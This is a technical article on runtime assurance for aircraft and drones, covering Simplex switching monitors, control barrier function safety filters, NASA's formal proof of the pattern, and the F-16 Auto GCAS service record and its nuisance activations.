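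Some designs avoid abrupt changes by blending the two controllers' commands, giving the backup more weight as the aircraft approaches the edge of R. This can be dangerous. If the complex function steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, the average of the two commands steers the aircraft straight into it. Jäger and colleagues reject blending mainly because it is hard to prove safe.

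Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can also make a system unstable, even if each would be stable alone. A common precaution is to require a minimum time in each mode, but Jäger and colleagues do not. Their robot returns control to the learned controller once V has fallen below a set value, and they argue that any amount of switching is stable from then on. That argument holds if every controller reduces V, but nobody has shown that the learned controller does, so the robot's safety after the return depends on the monitor's next prediction.

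### NASA's proof of the pattern

In 2024 a NASA team, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a computer-checked proof to show that the Simplex pattern works under stated conditions. They wrote the whole system as a hybrid program, a model that combines software decisions with continuous motion:

((?M ; monitored α) ∪ (?¬M ; β))*

Here α is the complex function, β is the backup and M is the condition under which α may fly. The question mark means "continue only if this is true", ∪ is a choice and the star means any number of repetitions. The complex function flies while M holds, and the backup takes over when M fails. The model assumes only that no more than τ seconds pass between checks, so the monitor may not detect a violation instantly.

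The theorem uses a further condition, G, which describes the states in which the backup may take over. G therefore has to lie within the recoverable set. The aircraft always satisfies the safety property S if engineers can prove three things:

- At the start, S is true, and M or G is true as well.
- If the complex function flies from a safe state, with checks at least every τ seconds, S remains true, and G is true whenever M is false.
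- From any state in which G is true, S remains true however long the backup flies.

The proof covers the general pattern, but engineers still have to prove these three statements for their own aircraft. The statement about the complex function is the hardest to prove because α is supposed to be a black box. If α could do anything between two checks, the proof would fail. Slagel and colleagues therefore assume a maximum speed in their examples, which limits how far the aircraft can travel in τ seconds.

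One example is a drone in a street between tall buildings that meets another aircraft head-on. The backup keeps the drone's forward speed and accelerates sideways at A until the two are D metres apart laterally, which takes √(2D/A) seconds. Both aircraft fly at no more than V, so the complex function may stay in control while the distance between them is greater than

D + 2V · (τ + √(2D/A))

As rough guesses for a small drone, I take a sideways distance of D = 50 metres, a sideways acceleration of A = 4 metres per second squared, a speed of V = 20 metres per second and a check every half second. The sideways move then takes 5 seconds, and the drone has to start it when the other aircraft is 270 metres away. Lengthening the interval between checks by one second would add 40 metres. The calculation assumes that the other aircraft flies straight on, and would not hold if that aircraft turned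 to the same side as the drone.

In another example, a fixed-wing aircraft must stay inside a circular airspace. The complex function may fly in an inner circle, and a ring around it gives the backup room to turn back towards the centre. The ring must be as wide as the distance flown in τ seconds plus twice the turning radius. For speeds of up to 30 metres per second in each of the two map directions, a turn rate of 0.2 radians per second and a check every half second, the ring is about 445 metres wide, and the inner circle needs a radius of more than 600 metres. In the smallest such airspace, the complex function can use only a third of the area. The backup always turns anticlockwise, even when a clockwise turn would be shorter, which keeps the proof simple but makes the ring wider.

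Slagel and colleagues also proved a version in which the complex function regains control. It requires M to be true whenever the condition for keeping the backup in charge is false. Another theorem, about regaining M, shows only that at least one possible run of the system leads back to M, not that every run does.

The proof applies to the model, so an error in the flight code, a wrong position from a sensor or a gust of wind can still make the system fail. In the model, the backup also acts the moment it takes over, so a designer has to allow for the response time of real motors. Slagel and colleagues state that they do not address the many difficulties of putting runtime assurance into an industrial product. *Embedding Differential Dynamic Logic in PVS* (2024) describes a limit of their proof tool, which represents a program only by the states in which its runs start and end. This suits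 a property such as "the aircraft is inside the airspace", but the tool could not yet express properties in temporal logic, such as a requirement that a turn follow within 15 seconds.

### Several backup functions

Since R depends on the backup, an aircraft with several backups can let the complex function fly wherever at least one of them could recover. Jäger and colleagues tested this on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They compared 24 settings of a standard path-following controller and kept two. The slower one, at 1 metre per second, could recover from more states, while the faster one, at 1.5 metres per second, returned to the path sooner.

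In each cycle, the monitor predicts the robot's next state and checks whether either of the two backups can recover from it. If neither can, the last backup that passed the check takes over. During the recovery, the robot may switch to the faster backup once that backup can handle its current state. It can't switch back, so the two don't keep alternating. Jäger and colleagues computed a separate recoverable region for each range of path curvature, and the monitor considers only the ranges that the robot is about to meet.

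The first test of the design was a simulation that used the same equations as the computed regions. In 1,000 runs for each set-up, the steering command was reversed for three seconds. The robot never strayed more than 1 metre from the path, although the monitor predicted only one 0.05-second cycle ahead. Using both backups brought a small gain, as the monitor let the robot drift 44 centimetres on average before switching, compared with 41 and 39 centimetres for the single backups.

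On the real robot, predicting one cycle ahead failed with every set-up, and the robot strayed between 5 and 11 metres. The equations did not include the robot's wheel slip or motor delay. With a prediction of ten cycles, or half a second, each backup on its own kept the robot within the limit in all 86 interventions. When the two backups were used together, the robot exceeded the limit in 3 of 43 interventions, after switching to the faster backup during a recovery. All the set-ups stayed within the limit only with a prediction of 15 cycles, when the robot strayed at most 68 centimetres.

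For aircraft, the lesson concerns the term v · t in the descent formula. The theory allowed a delay of 0.05 seconds, but the robot needed at least ten times as much. Jäger and colleagues found the right figure by experiment, so the mathematical guarantee for the idealised robot doesn't carry over to the real one. With a prediction of 12 cycles, a neural network trained on human driving then drove the robot along an urban route three times. The robot stayed within 41 centimetres of the path and needed about one short intervention per run.

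### Cooperation between the two controllers

In a standard Simplex design, the backup overrides the complex function without giving a reason. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) let the two exchange information. They developed the design for cars and tested it only in simulation, with stationary obstacles.

When a proposed action fails the safety check, the safety layer sends the violated constraint, such as the position of an overlooked obstacle, to the learned planner, which then proposes another action. If that action also fails, the backup controller takes over. Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen action is always safe, provided that the check never approves an unsafe action and that a safe backup action is always available. The proof is short because the system can choose only the backup action or one that has passed the check. However, the proof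 does not account for the time needed to generate a second proposal. An aircraft descending at 100 metres per second would lose 20 metres of height while waiting 0.2 seconds for one.

In the nuPlan driving simulator, cars with this link completed their route in 29 of 39 runs, although the planner had initially missed an obstacle in their lane. In the CARLA simulator, cars whose safety layer could only brake avoided the obstacle but never finished their route. These results are only loosely comparable because the planners differed as well as the simulators.

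The safety layer can also use information from the learned software, though safety standards normally forbid this. In CARLA, the safety layer found obstacles with its own laser-based detector but used the learned software's lane markings to judge whether an obstacle was in the car's path. With an obstacle in the next lane, the car finished 7 of 10 runs, compared with 1 of 10 when the safety layer ignored the lanes and braked for anything close. The car had no collisions in either case.

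Bansal and colleagues allow the safety layer to use the lane detector's output only if the lane detector and the learned obstacle detector are independent, meaning that neither uses the other's output, directly or through other functions. The safety layer then still protects the car when the obstacle detector alone fails. If the lane detector fails too, the safety layer may place a real obstacle in the wrong lane and only release the throttle. They calculate that, if every fault has a 50 per cent chance of spreading to the next function, a failure of both detectors leads to an unsafe outcome in 50 per cent of cases when the safety layer ignores the lanes, 62.5 per cent when it uses them and 75 per cent when there is no safety layer.

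They place such double failures outside the guarantee, as the older design did. How often these failures occur therefore matters a great deal, and the definition of independence doesn't determine that. In the CARLA tests, a single neural network detected both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and laser data, so one misleading scene could cause errors in both at once.

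## Correcting a command instead of replacing it

When a switching monitor rejects a command, it rejects all of it. If a drone is flying diagonally towards a fence, only the part of its motion towards the fence is dangerous, but the backup function stops the drone altogether. A safety filter removes the dangerous part and lets the rest through. Many filters for aircraft use a control barrier function, which limits how fast the aircraft may approach a hazard.

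### The barrier condition

Let h be a function of the aircraft's state that is positive or zero when the aircraft is safe and negative when it is not. For a fence, h can simply be the distance to the fence in metres. The filter permits only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number the designer chooses. The aircraft may approach quickly when h is large, but the permitted approach speed falls with h and reaches zero at the fence. As long as the condition holds, h after t seconds is at least e^(−αt) times its starting value. This lower bound shrinks but never reaches zero, so the aircraft never crosses the fence.

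The term αh spreads the slowdown over the aircraft's whole approach to the fence. In theory, it would be enough to require that h does not fall when the aircraft is exactly at the fence. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this is impractical because the boundary has no thickness, so the filter would not act until it was too late.

Suppose a drone is 50 metres from a fence and α is 0.2 per second. The closing speed may be at most 0.2 × 50 = 10 metres per second. If the planner outputs 15 metres per second, the filter reduces it to 10. At 25 metres from the fence, the limit is 5 metres per second.

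If the planner also requests 5 metres per second along the fence, the filter leaves that part alone. It finds the command to pass on by solving an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_req‖² over all available commands u for which dh/dt ≥ −αh

u_req is the requested command, and ‖u − u_req‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the components of u and u_req. If the request is 15 towards the fence and 5 along it, and the closing speed can be at most 10, the nearest allowed velocity is 10 towards the fence and 5 along it. A request that already meets the condition passes unchanged. Each hazard has its own h and adds its own condition.

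If dh/dt depends linearly on the command, this is a quadratic program, and standard solvers can find the best answer whenever one exists. Hobbs and colleagues call this type of gate an active set invariance filter, because it actively keeps the aircraft inside a set of states.

The condition can also allow for wind. If gusts may push the drone towards the fence at up to 3 metres per second, the condition has to hold in that worst case, so the filter permits a closing speed of only 7 metres per second.

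### Adding the braking distance

The fence example assumes that a drone can change speed instantly. Suppose the authorities close an area at short notice, and the new fence appears 50 metres ahead of a drone flying at 15 metres per second. If the drone can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 15²/(2 × 2) ≈ 56 metres to stop. The filter reduces the commanded speed to 10 metres per second, but the drone can't slow down in time and crosses the fence at 5 metres per second while braking as hard as it can. When the fence appeared, h was still positive, although the drone was already outside the recoverable set.

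This can also happen when nothing unexpected occurs. A drone approaching at 25 metres per second needs 156 metres to stop, but the filter first intervenes at 125 metres.

Hobbs and colleagues state two requirements that a barrier condition has to meet. Obeying it must keep the aircraft in the set, and from every state in the set, the aircraft must have at least one command that obeys it. Distance alone meets the first requirement but not the second. The repair is to subtract the braking distance:

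h = d − v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance to the fence, v is the closing speed and a is the strongest available braking. When the drone is moving away from the fence, h is just d. At 50 metres and 15 metres per second, h is now −6, which correctly marks the state as unrecoverable. At 50 metres and 10 metres per second, h is 25.

The command is now an acceleration u, positive towards the fence, and the barrier condition becomes

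u ≤ a · (αh/v − 1)

At 50 metres and 10 metres per second, this gives 2 × (0.2 × 25/10 − 1) = −1, so the drone must brake at 1 metre per second squared or harder. Full braking satisfies the condition whenever h is positive or zero, because it shrinks the distance to the fence and the braking distance by the same amount, which keeps h constant.

The value of α determines how early the filter acts. If the drone flies at a steady 15 metres per second and α is 0.2, the filter starts to slow it down at 131 metres. If α is 2, the filter starts braking at 64 metres and brakes much harder. A switching monitor could wait until just before 56 metres.

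Another way to handle acceleration commands is to apply the barrier condition twice. If h is only a distance, an acceleration doesn't affect dh/dt immediately, so the designer defines a second quantity, ψ = dh/dt + α₁h, and requires dψ/dt ≥ −α₂ψ, a condition that includes the acceleration. This is called a high-order control barrier function. It works for obstacles of many shapes, but it doesn't account for how hard the aircraft can brake.

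### Four ways to build a filter

Hobbs and colleagues classify runtime assurance designs by whether they switch to a backup or optimise the command, and by whether their recoverable set is explicit (stored before the flight) or implicit (found by simulating the backup in flight).

| | Explicit set | Implicit set |
|---|---|---|
| **Switching** | Checks whether the next state is in a stored set, and otherwise hands over to the backup. Example: resolving conflicts between aircraft. | Simulates the backup from the next state, and hands over if the simulated flight fails. Example: Auto GCAS. |
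| **Optimising** | Uses a formula for h, such as the fence with braking distance. Example: the Robotarium, a laboratory with swarms of small robots. | Simulates the backup and limits how fast each point of the simulated path may approach a hazard. Example: collision avoidance for fixed-wing aircraft. |

In a simulation of a vehicle accelerating towards an obstacle, with ten control updates per second, all four designs allowed the vehicle to use much the same range of positions and speeds. The switching designs kept the requested acceleration for longer, then jumped between full acceleration and full braking. The optimising designs intervened slightly earlier and more gradually because of the α term.

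The designs differ more in how much engineering work and computation they need. The explicit optimising filter is the only one of the four that can work without a backup function, but engineers have to find a suitable h, which is hard for an aircraft with many state variables. The implicit optimising filter avoids that search but requires a lot of computation. Besides simulating the backup, it has to calculate how each point of the simulated path would move if the current state were slightly different. With eight state variables, it has to track 64 additional quantities through the simulation.

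Sources disagree about whether optimising filters give smooth control. Hobbs and colleagues write that optimising removes the rapid back-and-forth of a switching design, whereas Jäger and colleagues reject optimising filters partly because they cause rapid back-and-forth. Both can be right, depending on α. In the fence example, at 10 metres per second, an error of half a metre in the measured distance changes the braking limit by 0.02 metres per second squared if α is 0.2. If α is 10, the same error changes the limit by 1 metre per second squared, which is half the drone's maximum braking, so a noisy position signal would make the drone jerk. A designer who raises α to let the drone use more of the space near the fence therefore loses much of the smoothness.

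Jäger and colleagues raise a stronger objection about computing time. If the aircraft's motion does not depend linearly on the command, the optimisation is no longer a quadratic program, and it is hard to guarantee that a solver will finish before the next command is due. The problem is manageable for small quadratic programs. In *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, Rahmadiansah (2026) solves a two-dimensional one by listing every command that could be the answer and testing each. With three obstacles there are at most 29 candidates, so the work is bounded. With 28 obstacles there would be up to 529, each needing more tests.

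Switching is easier to verify overall. The backup flies a manoeuvre that engineers have chosen and tested, whereas an optimising filter produces a different path for each request. For the filter, engineers have to prove that h leaves a permitted command in every state, and they have to verify the solver. People also find a fixed manoeuvre easier to trust. Hobbs and colleagues report that F-16 pilots accepted Auto GCAS partly because it rolls the wings level and pulls up, as they had been trained to do.

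With an optimising filter, the safety guarantee still does not depend on the complex function, which is an important advantage of runtime assurance. The draft paper *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how a gate can lose this independence. Suppose a gate runs a statistical test on each proposal and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the unsafe ones. If a planner responds to each rejection with a new proposal, and the errors are independent, the gate has a 40 per cent chance of accepting one of the first ten unsafe proposals. A barrier filter calculates the whole set of permitted commands from the aircraft's state, so repeated attempts don't help an unsafe command through. This assumes that the filter knows the full state and has a correct model of the aircraft.

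### When no command satisfies every condition

In the example of the suddenly closed area, the repaired condition requires the drone to brake at 2.17 metres per second squared, but it can brake at only 2, so the optimisation has no solution. Two hazards can cause the same problem even if the drone could avoid either alone. If an obstacle on the left requires the drone to accelerate to the right, and one on the right requires it to accelerate to the left, no command satisfies both requirements.

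Rahmadiansah tested how such failures depend on the available acceleration. In a simulation with three round obstacles, each about a metre in radius, a quadrotor had to follow a curved path that ran through two of them. The filter applied the barrier condition twice, as described above, and added a safety margin of 45 centimetres. With an acceleration limit of 0.75 metres per second squared or more, the filter always found a permitted command and kept the drone outside the margin. With a limit of 0.5, it found no permitted command at 352 of the recorded time steps, and the drone flew to within 30 centimetres of an obstacle's centre, almost exactly where it flew without a filter.

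This happened because, when the optimisation failed, the program passed on the requested acceleration, reduced only to fit the drone's limits. That gave control back to the controller that was steering into the obstacle. Rahmadiansah says this fallback carries no guarantee. Braking as hard as possible would have been better, though it might not have prevented the collision.

Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup function in case the optimisation fails, even in designs that otherwise don't need one. But the backup can't exceed the aircraft's physical limits. If the filter calls it only after the optimisation has failed, the aircraft may already have left the recoverable set, so the handover should come earlier.

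The other remedy is to relax the conditions. The filter adds a variable s for the size of the violation and a price p for it:

minimise ‖u − u_req‖² + p · s² over all available u and s ≥ 0 for which dh/dt ≥ −αh − s

This problem always has a solution, because s can be as large as necessary. The aircraft's physical limits still apply, since a filter can't relax them. The choice of p strongly affects how the filter responds. Suppose the drone is 50 metres from the fence and the planner asks it to hold its speed of 15 metres per second. If p is 0.01, the filter brakes at only 0.8 metres per second squared, because it penalizes departing from the request more than the violation. If p is 1, it brakes at the full 2 metres per second squared, and the drone still crosses the fence, but at 5 metres per second instead of about 12.

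Relaxing the condition also weakens the filter when the aircraft could meet the original one. At 50 metres and 10 metres per second, braking at 1 metre per second squared satisfies the original condition. With p at 1, the relaxed filter brakes at only 0.96, because a tiny violation is penalised less than the last bit of braking. A designer can avoid this by running two optimisations in sequence. The first finds the smallest possible violation, which is zero in normal flight. The second limits the violation to that amount and picks the command closest to the request.

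With several hazards, each condition can have its own s and its own penalty, so that the filter relaxes the geofence before it relaxes the ground clearance. The designers have to rank the hazards beforehand to set these penalties.

### Quadrotors among obstacles

Rahmadiansah's simulated drone can reach any acceleration within its limits instantly, but a real quadrotor has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. The filter in *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Liu, İdikut et al., 2026) accounts for this. The turning force of the propellers changes the drone's rate of rotation, which changes its tilt, then its speed and then its position. Because position comes fourth in this chain, the filter applies the barrier condition four times. It corrects the thrust and turning forces directly, so it can't command an acceleration that a separate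 attitude controller then fails to deliver.

They first simulated 300 flights, each through a different random arrangement of 12, 20 or 28 obstacles. The drone never hit anything, though a true collision rate of up to about 1 per cent would still be compatible with that result. It reached its goal in 88, 84 and 89 of the 100 flights at each level, respectively. In the other 39 flights it stopped at the edge of an obstacle's safety zone and stayed there.

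These deadlocks occur because the filter chooses each command for the present moment only and can't plan a detour. If an obstacle is directly between the drone and its goal, the permitted command closest to "straight ahead" may be to stop. A hovering drone is safe in a deadlock until its battery runs low, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop, so its filter needs a backup such as a turn. Liu and colleagues leave deadlocks to future work. A mission-level gate or planner could detect that the drone has stopped making progress and choose another route.

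They then flew a real quadrotor three times through an indoor course with nine cylinders standing in for trees and barrels. The planned path was a straight line through some of the cylinders. Cameras around the room measured the drone's position 240 times a second, and an onboard computer ran the filter 250 times a second, finishing each calculation within the 4 milliseconds available. All three flights reached the goal without a collision.

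At its closest, Liu and colleagues' drone was at most about half a centimetre from the edge of an obstacle's safety zone, and it hit nothing because the zone was larger than the obstacle. The paper gives this distance as about 5.5 centimetres. It defines h as the squared distance from the obstacle's centre minus the squared radius of the zone, and the smallest recorded value was 0.00311. The reported distance is roughly the square root of that value, but taking the square root of a difference between two squares doesn't give the distance to the zone's edge. The half-centimetre limit follows from the value of h and the zones' radius, which was at least 30 centimetres.

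Rahmadiansah's drone also cleared the safety zones by a millimetre or less. A filter that changes commands as little as possible will often let the aircraft fly right up to the limit, so designers have to build any allowance for delay or position error into h.

### An F-16 with a blending filter

The filter in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* uses an implicit set but does not optimise, which spares it the costly calculation of how the simulated path would shift. The aircraft simulates a level 180-degree turn from its current state, and h is the smallest margin to any limit along the way, including a check that the aircraft completes the turn. The filter then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

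u = (1 − λ) · u_pilot + λ · u_backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

The designer chooses β. When h is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot has control. At the edge of the recoverable set, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. This partly answers the objection that the average of two safe commands can be unsafe, because the two commands are not averaged at the edge. The proof assumes, however, that the backup's command changes smoothly with the aircraft's state. The turn went left or right, whichever was shorter, so for an aircraft heading straight at a fence, a tiny change in heading could reverse the turn's direction.

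Test pilots flew the system on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in five flights in September 2024. The 14 tests covered limits on g-force, altitude and position, separately and together, and the pilots tried to exceed the limits. In one test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly above that range and then below it. The aircraft stayed within the limits, and λ never quite reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. In another, the aircraft flew straight at a geofence. The filter banked it until it flew parallel to the fence, and kept it parallel for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll back towards the closed area.

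The paper reports a success rate of 100 per cent, but this counts tests that exceeded the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. The software enforced this limit by capping the command, and the aircraft's response overshot the cap because the real controls behaved in more complex ways than the model. When the pilot kept pushing against the altitude floor, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control shifted between pilot and backup. The filter also began to act rather far from the floor. A more abrupt λ would reduce the bouncing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some authority near the limit.

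The tests are good evidence that such a filter can run on a fast aircraft with a simplified model of its motion. They are weaker evidence about learned software, since a human supplied all the commands and a neural network could change its commands much faster than a pilot can. The paper's lead author, Andrew Singletary, also heads 3Laws, a company that develops this kind of safety software. In some tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The model did not treat airspeed as a controlled quantity, and no h protected it. The team suggests adding limits on pitch and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

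## What flight experience shows

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has been used in ordinary F-16 flights since late 2014, so it has a service record, which no simulation or week of flight tests can provide. It is designed only to stop pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground, which engineers call controlled flight into terrain. This can happen when high g-forces make pilots faint, when they lose track of which way is up, or when they concentrate too long on a target. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), controlled flight into terrain accounts for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

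### From terrain scan to pull-up

NASA's Mark Skoog lists the computer's steps in his slides, *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*. The computer relies on GPS and a digital terrain map for the aircraft's state and a description of the ground, as the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* explains. It scans the map around the aircraft's present and predicted positions and reduces the terrain to a simpler profile. It then predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. Both the profile and the path include an allowance for error.

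The system does not intervene while the predicted path clears the profile. When the two touch and the data pass an integrity check, the autopilot abruptly rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the terrain. The pilot can end this manoeuvre at any time, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, and a disoriented pilot can also start a recovery manually. If the pilot does not end the manoeuvre, the system returns control at a safe altitude, Asia Times reported.

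Press accounts sometimes describe a different trigger. In Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026), the system alerts the pilot and takes over if the pilot does not respond. In the Edwards description, the predicted path alone triggers the system, so the monitor never has to determine whether the pilot is conscious, a check that would be far harder to verify than a comparison of two curves.

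In 2016 a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard fainted during a high-speed manoeuvre. The automatic recovery began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots (1,100 feet per second), and less than 30 seconds passed between the loss of control and the full recovery, according to Fighter Sweep. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the student regained consciousness during the pull-up and pulled harder.

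### Why it acts so late

The designers had three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because on almost every flight the aircraft is in no danger of hitting the ground, and a system that pulled up because of faulty position data could turn a safe flight into a fatal one. If its data is unreliable, the system therefore has to leave the pilot in control, even though the ground may be close.

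The second priority determines the timing. Fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose, and the system must not interrupt them while they can still pull out on their own. Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot is firing at a ground target in a 15-degree dive at 480 knots. The aircraft descends 210 feet per second. A 5 g pull-up uses about 170 feet, and a one-second delay raises the height needed to about 380 feet. If the designers added a three-second safety margin, the system would act at about 1,010 feet, and a pilot who meant to keep firing down to 700 feet would lose the target on every pass.

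A recovery that starts at the last moment has to be violent, and an error of a few hundred feet in the terrain map could use up the whole margin. An uncrewed aircraft with no reason to dive at the ground doesn't need to wait that long, so its designers can choose a gentler recovery that starts earlier.

### Saves and accidents

The most recent dated count comes from Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA. On 2 December 2026 the head of its Israeli division credited Auto GCAS with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The government's own figure, on an undated web page, is one lower on each count. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September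 2014. (Some F-16s have two seats, which would explain the extra pilot.)

Counting an Auto GCAS activation as a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. In December 2025, a Taiwanese pilot fainted in an F-16V without Auto GCAS and fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet. He woke after repeated radio calls from another pilot and flew home, as NOWnews reported in *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). If the aircraft had carried the system and it had activated a little lower down, the event might well have been recorded as a save. The count probably includes some pilots who would have recovered unaided, though this case doesn't cast doubt on the other saves.

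The Air Force Research Laboratory also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. The service record is too short to confirm this. Even if the system had recovered the aircraft in 12 out of 12 emergencies, its true success rate could be as low as 78 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The tests that ended in 2010 provide a larger sample, with 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 flights and no failures, according to Air Combat Command. But test crews set up those situations and were presumably conscious, so the results may not apply to all real emergencies.

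Several known accidents lie outside what the system could have done:

- In November and December 2014, two F-16 pilots died after becoming disoriented, one over the Gulf of Mexico and one on a landing approach in the Middle East. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the Air Force had only just begun to fit the system, in September of that year.
- In 2023 an F-16C crashed in a South Korean field after partially losing power, as Cohen (2024) reports in *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*. Auto GCAS is meant for working aircraft whose pilots have lost control of the situation.
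- In January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16V disappeared off the island's east coast. Taiwan had ordered Auto GCAS but not yet installed it.

The Taiwanese loss also raises the question of whether a safety system can work when the aircraft's other computers fail. The air force said a computer failure could have caused the crash. Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, warned in NOWnews against blaming the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system takes its data from the mission computer and can't act if that computer fails. Brat and Pai address this kind of shared dependency by requiring that the monitor and backup survive a fault in the complex function.

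None of these accidents is known to have involved an active system that failed to prevent a crash. This is weak evidence that no such case exists, because Lockheed Martin and the laboratory publish counts of saves but no list of failures.

### Nuisance activations

A nuisance activation is an intervention when there is no real danger. Sandboxx's *Complete the mission or follow the rules?* reports that in the early years of Auto GCAS, "nuisance pull-ups" irritated some pilots so much that they switched the system off, which slowed its introduction. The article attributes these pull-ups to obstacles that weren't there. A wrong height in the terrain map could cause this, as could an error allowance that is too large for low flying.

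Because real emergencies are rare, nuisance activations can easily outnumber saves. Twelve saves in twelve years is an average of one a year. If 600 F-16s each make 200 flights a year, they make 120,000 flights in all. A needless pull-up on just one flight in a thousand would then mean 120 nuisance activations for every save, and almost every pilot who experienced an activation would have experienced a false one.

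A more sensitive monitor can prevent fewer crashes if pilots switch it off more often. If a monitor can catch 98 of 100 emergencies but pilots switch it off on a fifth of their flights, it prevents about 78 crashes, while one that can catch only 90 but always stays on prevents 90.

Sandboxx adds that the system improved and pilots became more familiar with it. Fighter Sweep's writer interviewed a number of current and former F-16 pilots and had not met one who disliked it. Those interviews were informal, and pilots who had heard about the saves had good reason to be forgiving.

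False alarms are still a problem with a learned controller, even though it can't get irritated and has no switch to turn the monitor off. A delivery drone that keeps retreating from nonexistent obstacles won't deliver anything, and its operator may respond by loosening the limits, which has much the same effect as a pilot turning the monitor off.

### What human pilots can't show about learned ones

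In runtime assurance terms, the F-16's pilot is the complex function. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that this function, treated as a black box, can be a person or a trained neural network, and that Auto GCAS itself contains no machine learning.

The flight record shows that a fixed monitor and a fixed manoeuvre can recover a fast aircraft without anyone knowing why its pilot stopped flying properly. This part of the record also applies to learned software.

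How often a recovery system has to act depends on who or what is flying. Trained pilots rarely bring an F-16 to the point where Auto GCAS must recover it. If the recovery fails in 2 per cent of emergencies, one emergency in 120,000 flights means one crash in 6 million flights. With the same recovery system, a learned controller that needed recovery once in every 100 flights would crash once in 5,000. A controller trained to fly as efficiently as possible might well need recovery often, since the shortest route over a ridge is also the lowest.

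Emergencies also differ between piloted and autonomous aircraft. An unconscious pilot mostly does nothing, and a conscious one usually helps once the danger is obvious, as the student did in 2016. A faulty network may steer back towards the ground as soon as it regains control. Pilots can also cancel a pull-up that the monitor triggers by mistake. An aircraft without a pilot needs another way to detect the monitor's mistakes.

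### Collisions between aircraft

The same partners have built a version for mid-air collisions, Auto ACAS, and one that covers both ground and mid-air collisions, Auto ICAS. Terrain can be mapped in advance, but another fighter can turn at any moment, so each aircraft needs current information about the other. Auto ICAS still lacks an operational data link to share this information. The Air Force Research Laboratory described that as the only technical gap preventing the system's introduction. It also cited a Pentagon projection that Auto ICAS on the F-16 and F-35 would save 18 aircraft and eight pilots by 2040.

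Auto GCAS itself has spread faster. The F-35 received it in 2019. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported plans to install it on two of the Navy's carrier aircraft. Israel plans to fit it to its F-16s, and Taiwan expects to finish equipping its fleet by 2028. Taiwan's project has taken years partly because its older F-16s have analogue flight controls, so engineers had to add a partly digital control computer before software could command a pull-up.

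Hook and Skoog report in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* that NASA restructured the ground-avoidance software between 2012 and 2017 to suit any type of aircraft. The software later became one of several monitors in the agency's system for small drones.

### Planned violations at Eglin

Testers can order the complex function of an uncrewed aircraft to break the rules, which would be reckless with people aboard. In July 2023 engineers at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida did this with a small drone, the Osprey MK III, by giving its autonomy software a route that crossed the boundaries of its permitted airspace. A separate watchdog program called TACE (Test of Autonomy in Complex Environments) sat between that software and the aircraft.

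Each time the drone came close to a boundary, TACE disconnected the autonomy software and sent the drone to a point chosen in advance. The drone made five flights over three days, for a total of 2.7 hours. TACE could also change what the autonomy software perceived, so engineers could test its reactions without endangering the aircraft.

The watchdog overrode the autonomy software, which was following its faulty route, although Sandboxx concluded that the drone's AI had made the right decision. The test shows that the gate could enforce a known boundary when the software's route would have crossed it, at least over a few short flights. It gives no evidence that the autonomy software had learned to stay within boundaries.

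### A neural network that avoids traffic

Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, used a neural network as the complex function and tested it in flight. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes the design. A test aircraft received the position of a second aircraft, the intruder, by radio. When the detect-and-avoid function raised an alert, a neural planner and a backup planner each proposed a way around the intruder. The runtime assurance software predicted the intruder's path and the path its own aircraft would take under each plan. It then selected one plan for the aircraft to fly.

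This monitor checks a whole plan, whereas Auto GCAS detects the last moment at which a single manoeuvre will work. The monitor can therefore reject a bad plan early, but it has to predict what the intruder will do. One test case involved replanning to extend how far ahead the monitor could assess the flight.

Other cases covered encounters from various directions and a moving area of bad weather. In the most informative case, the engineers installed a deliberately defective network. With a good network, the monitor might have had nothing to reject, and a successful flight would then have been little evidence that the monitor worked. Cofer's slides do not show how close the aircraft came to each other or how often the software chose the backup plan, so the tests demonstrate the design but do not measure its reliability.

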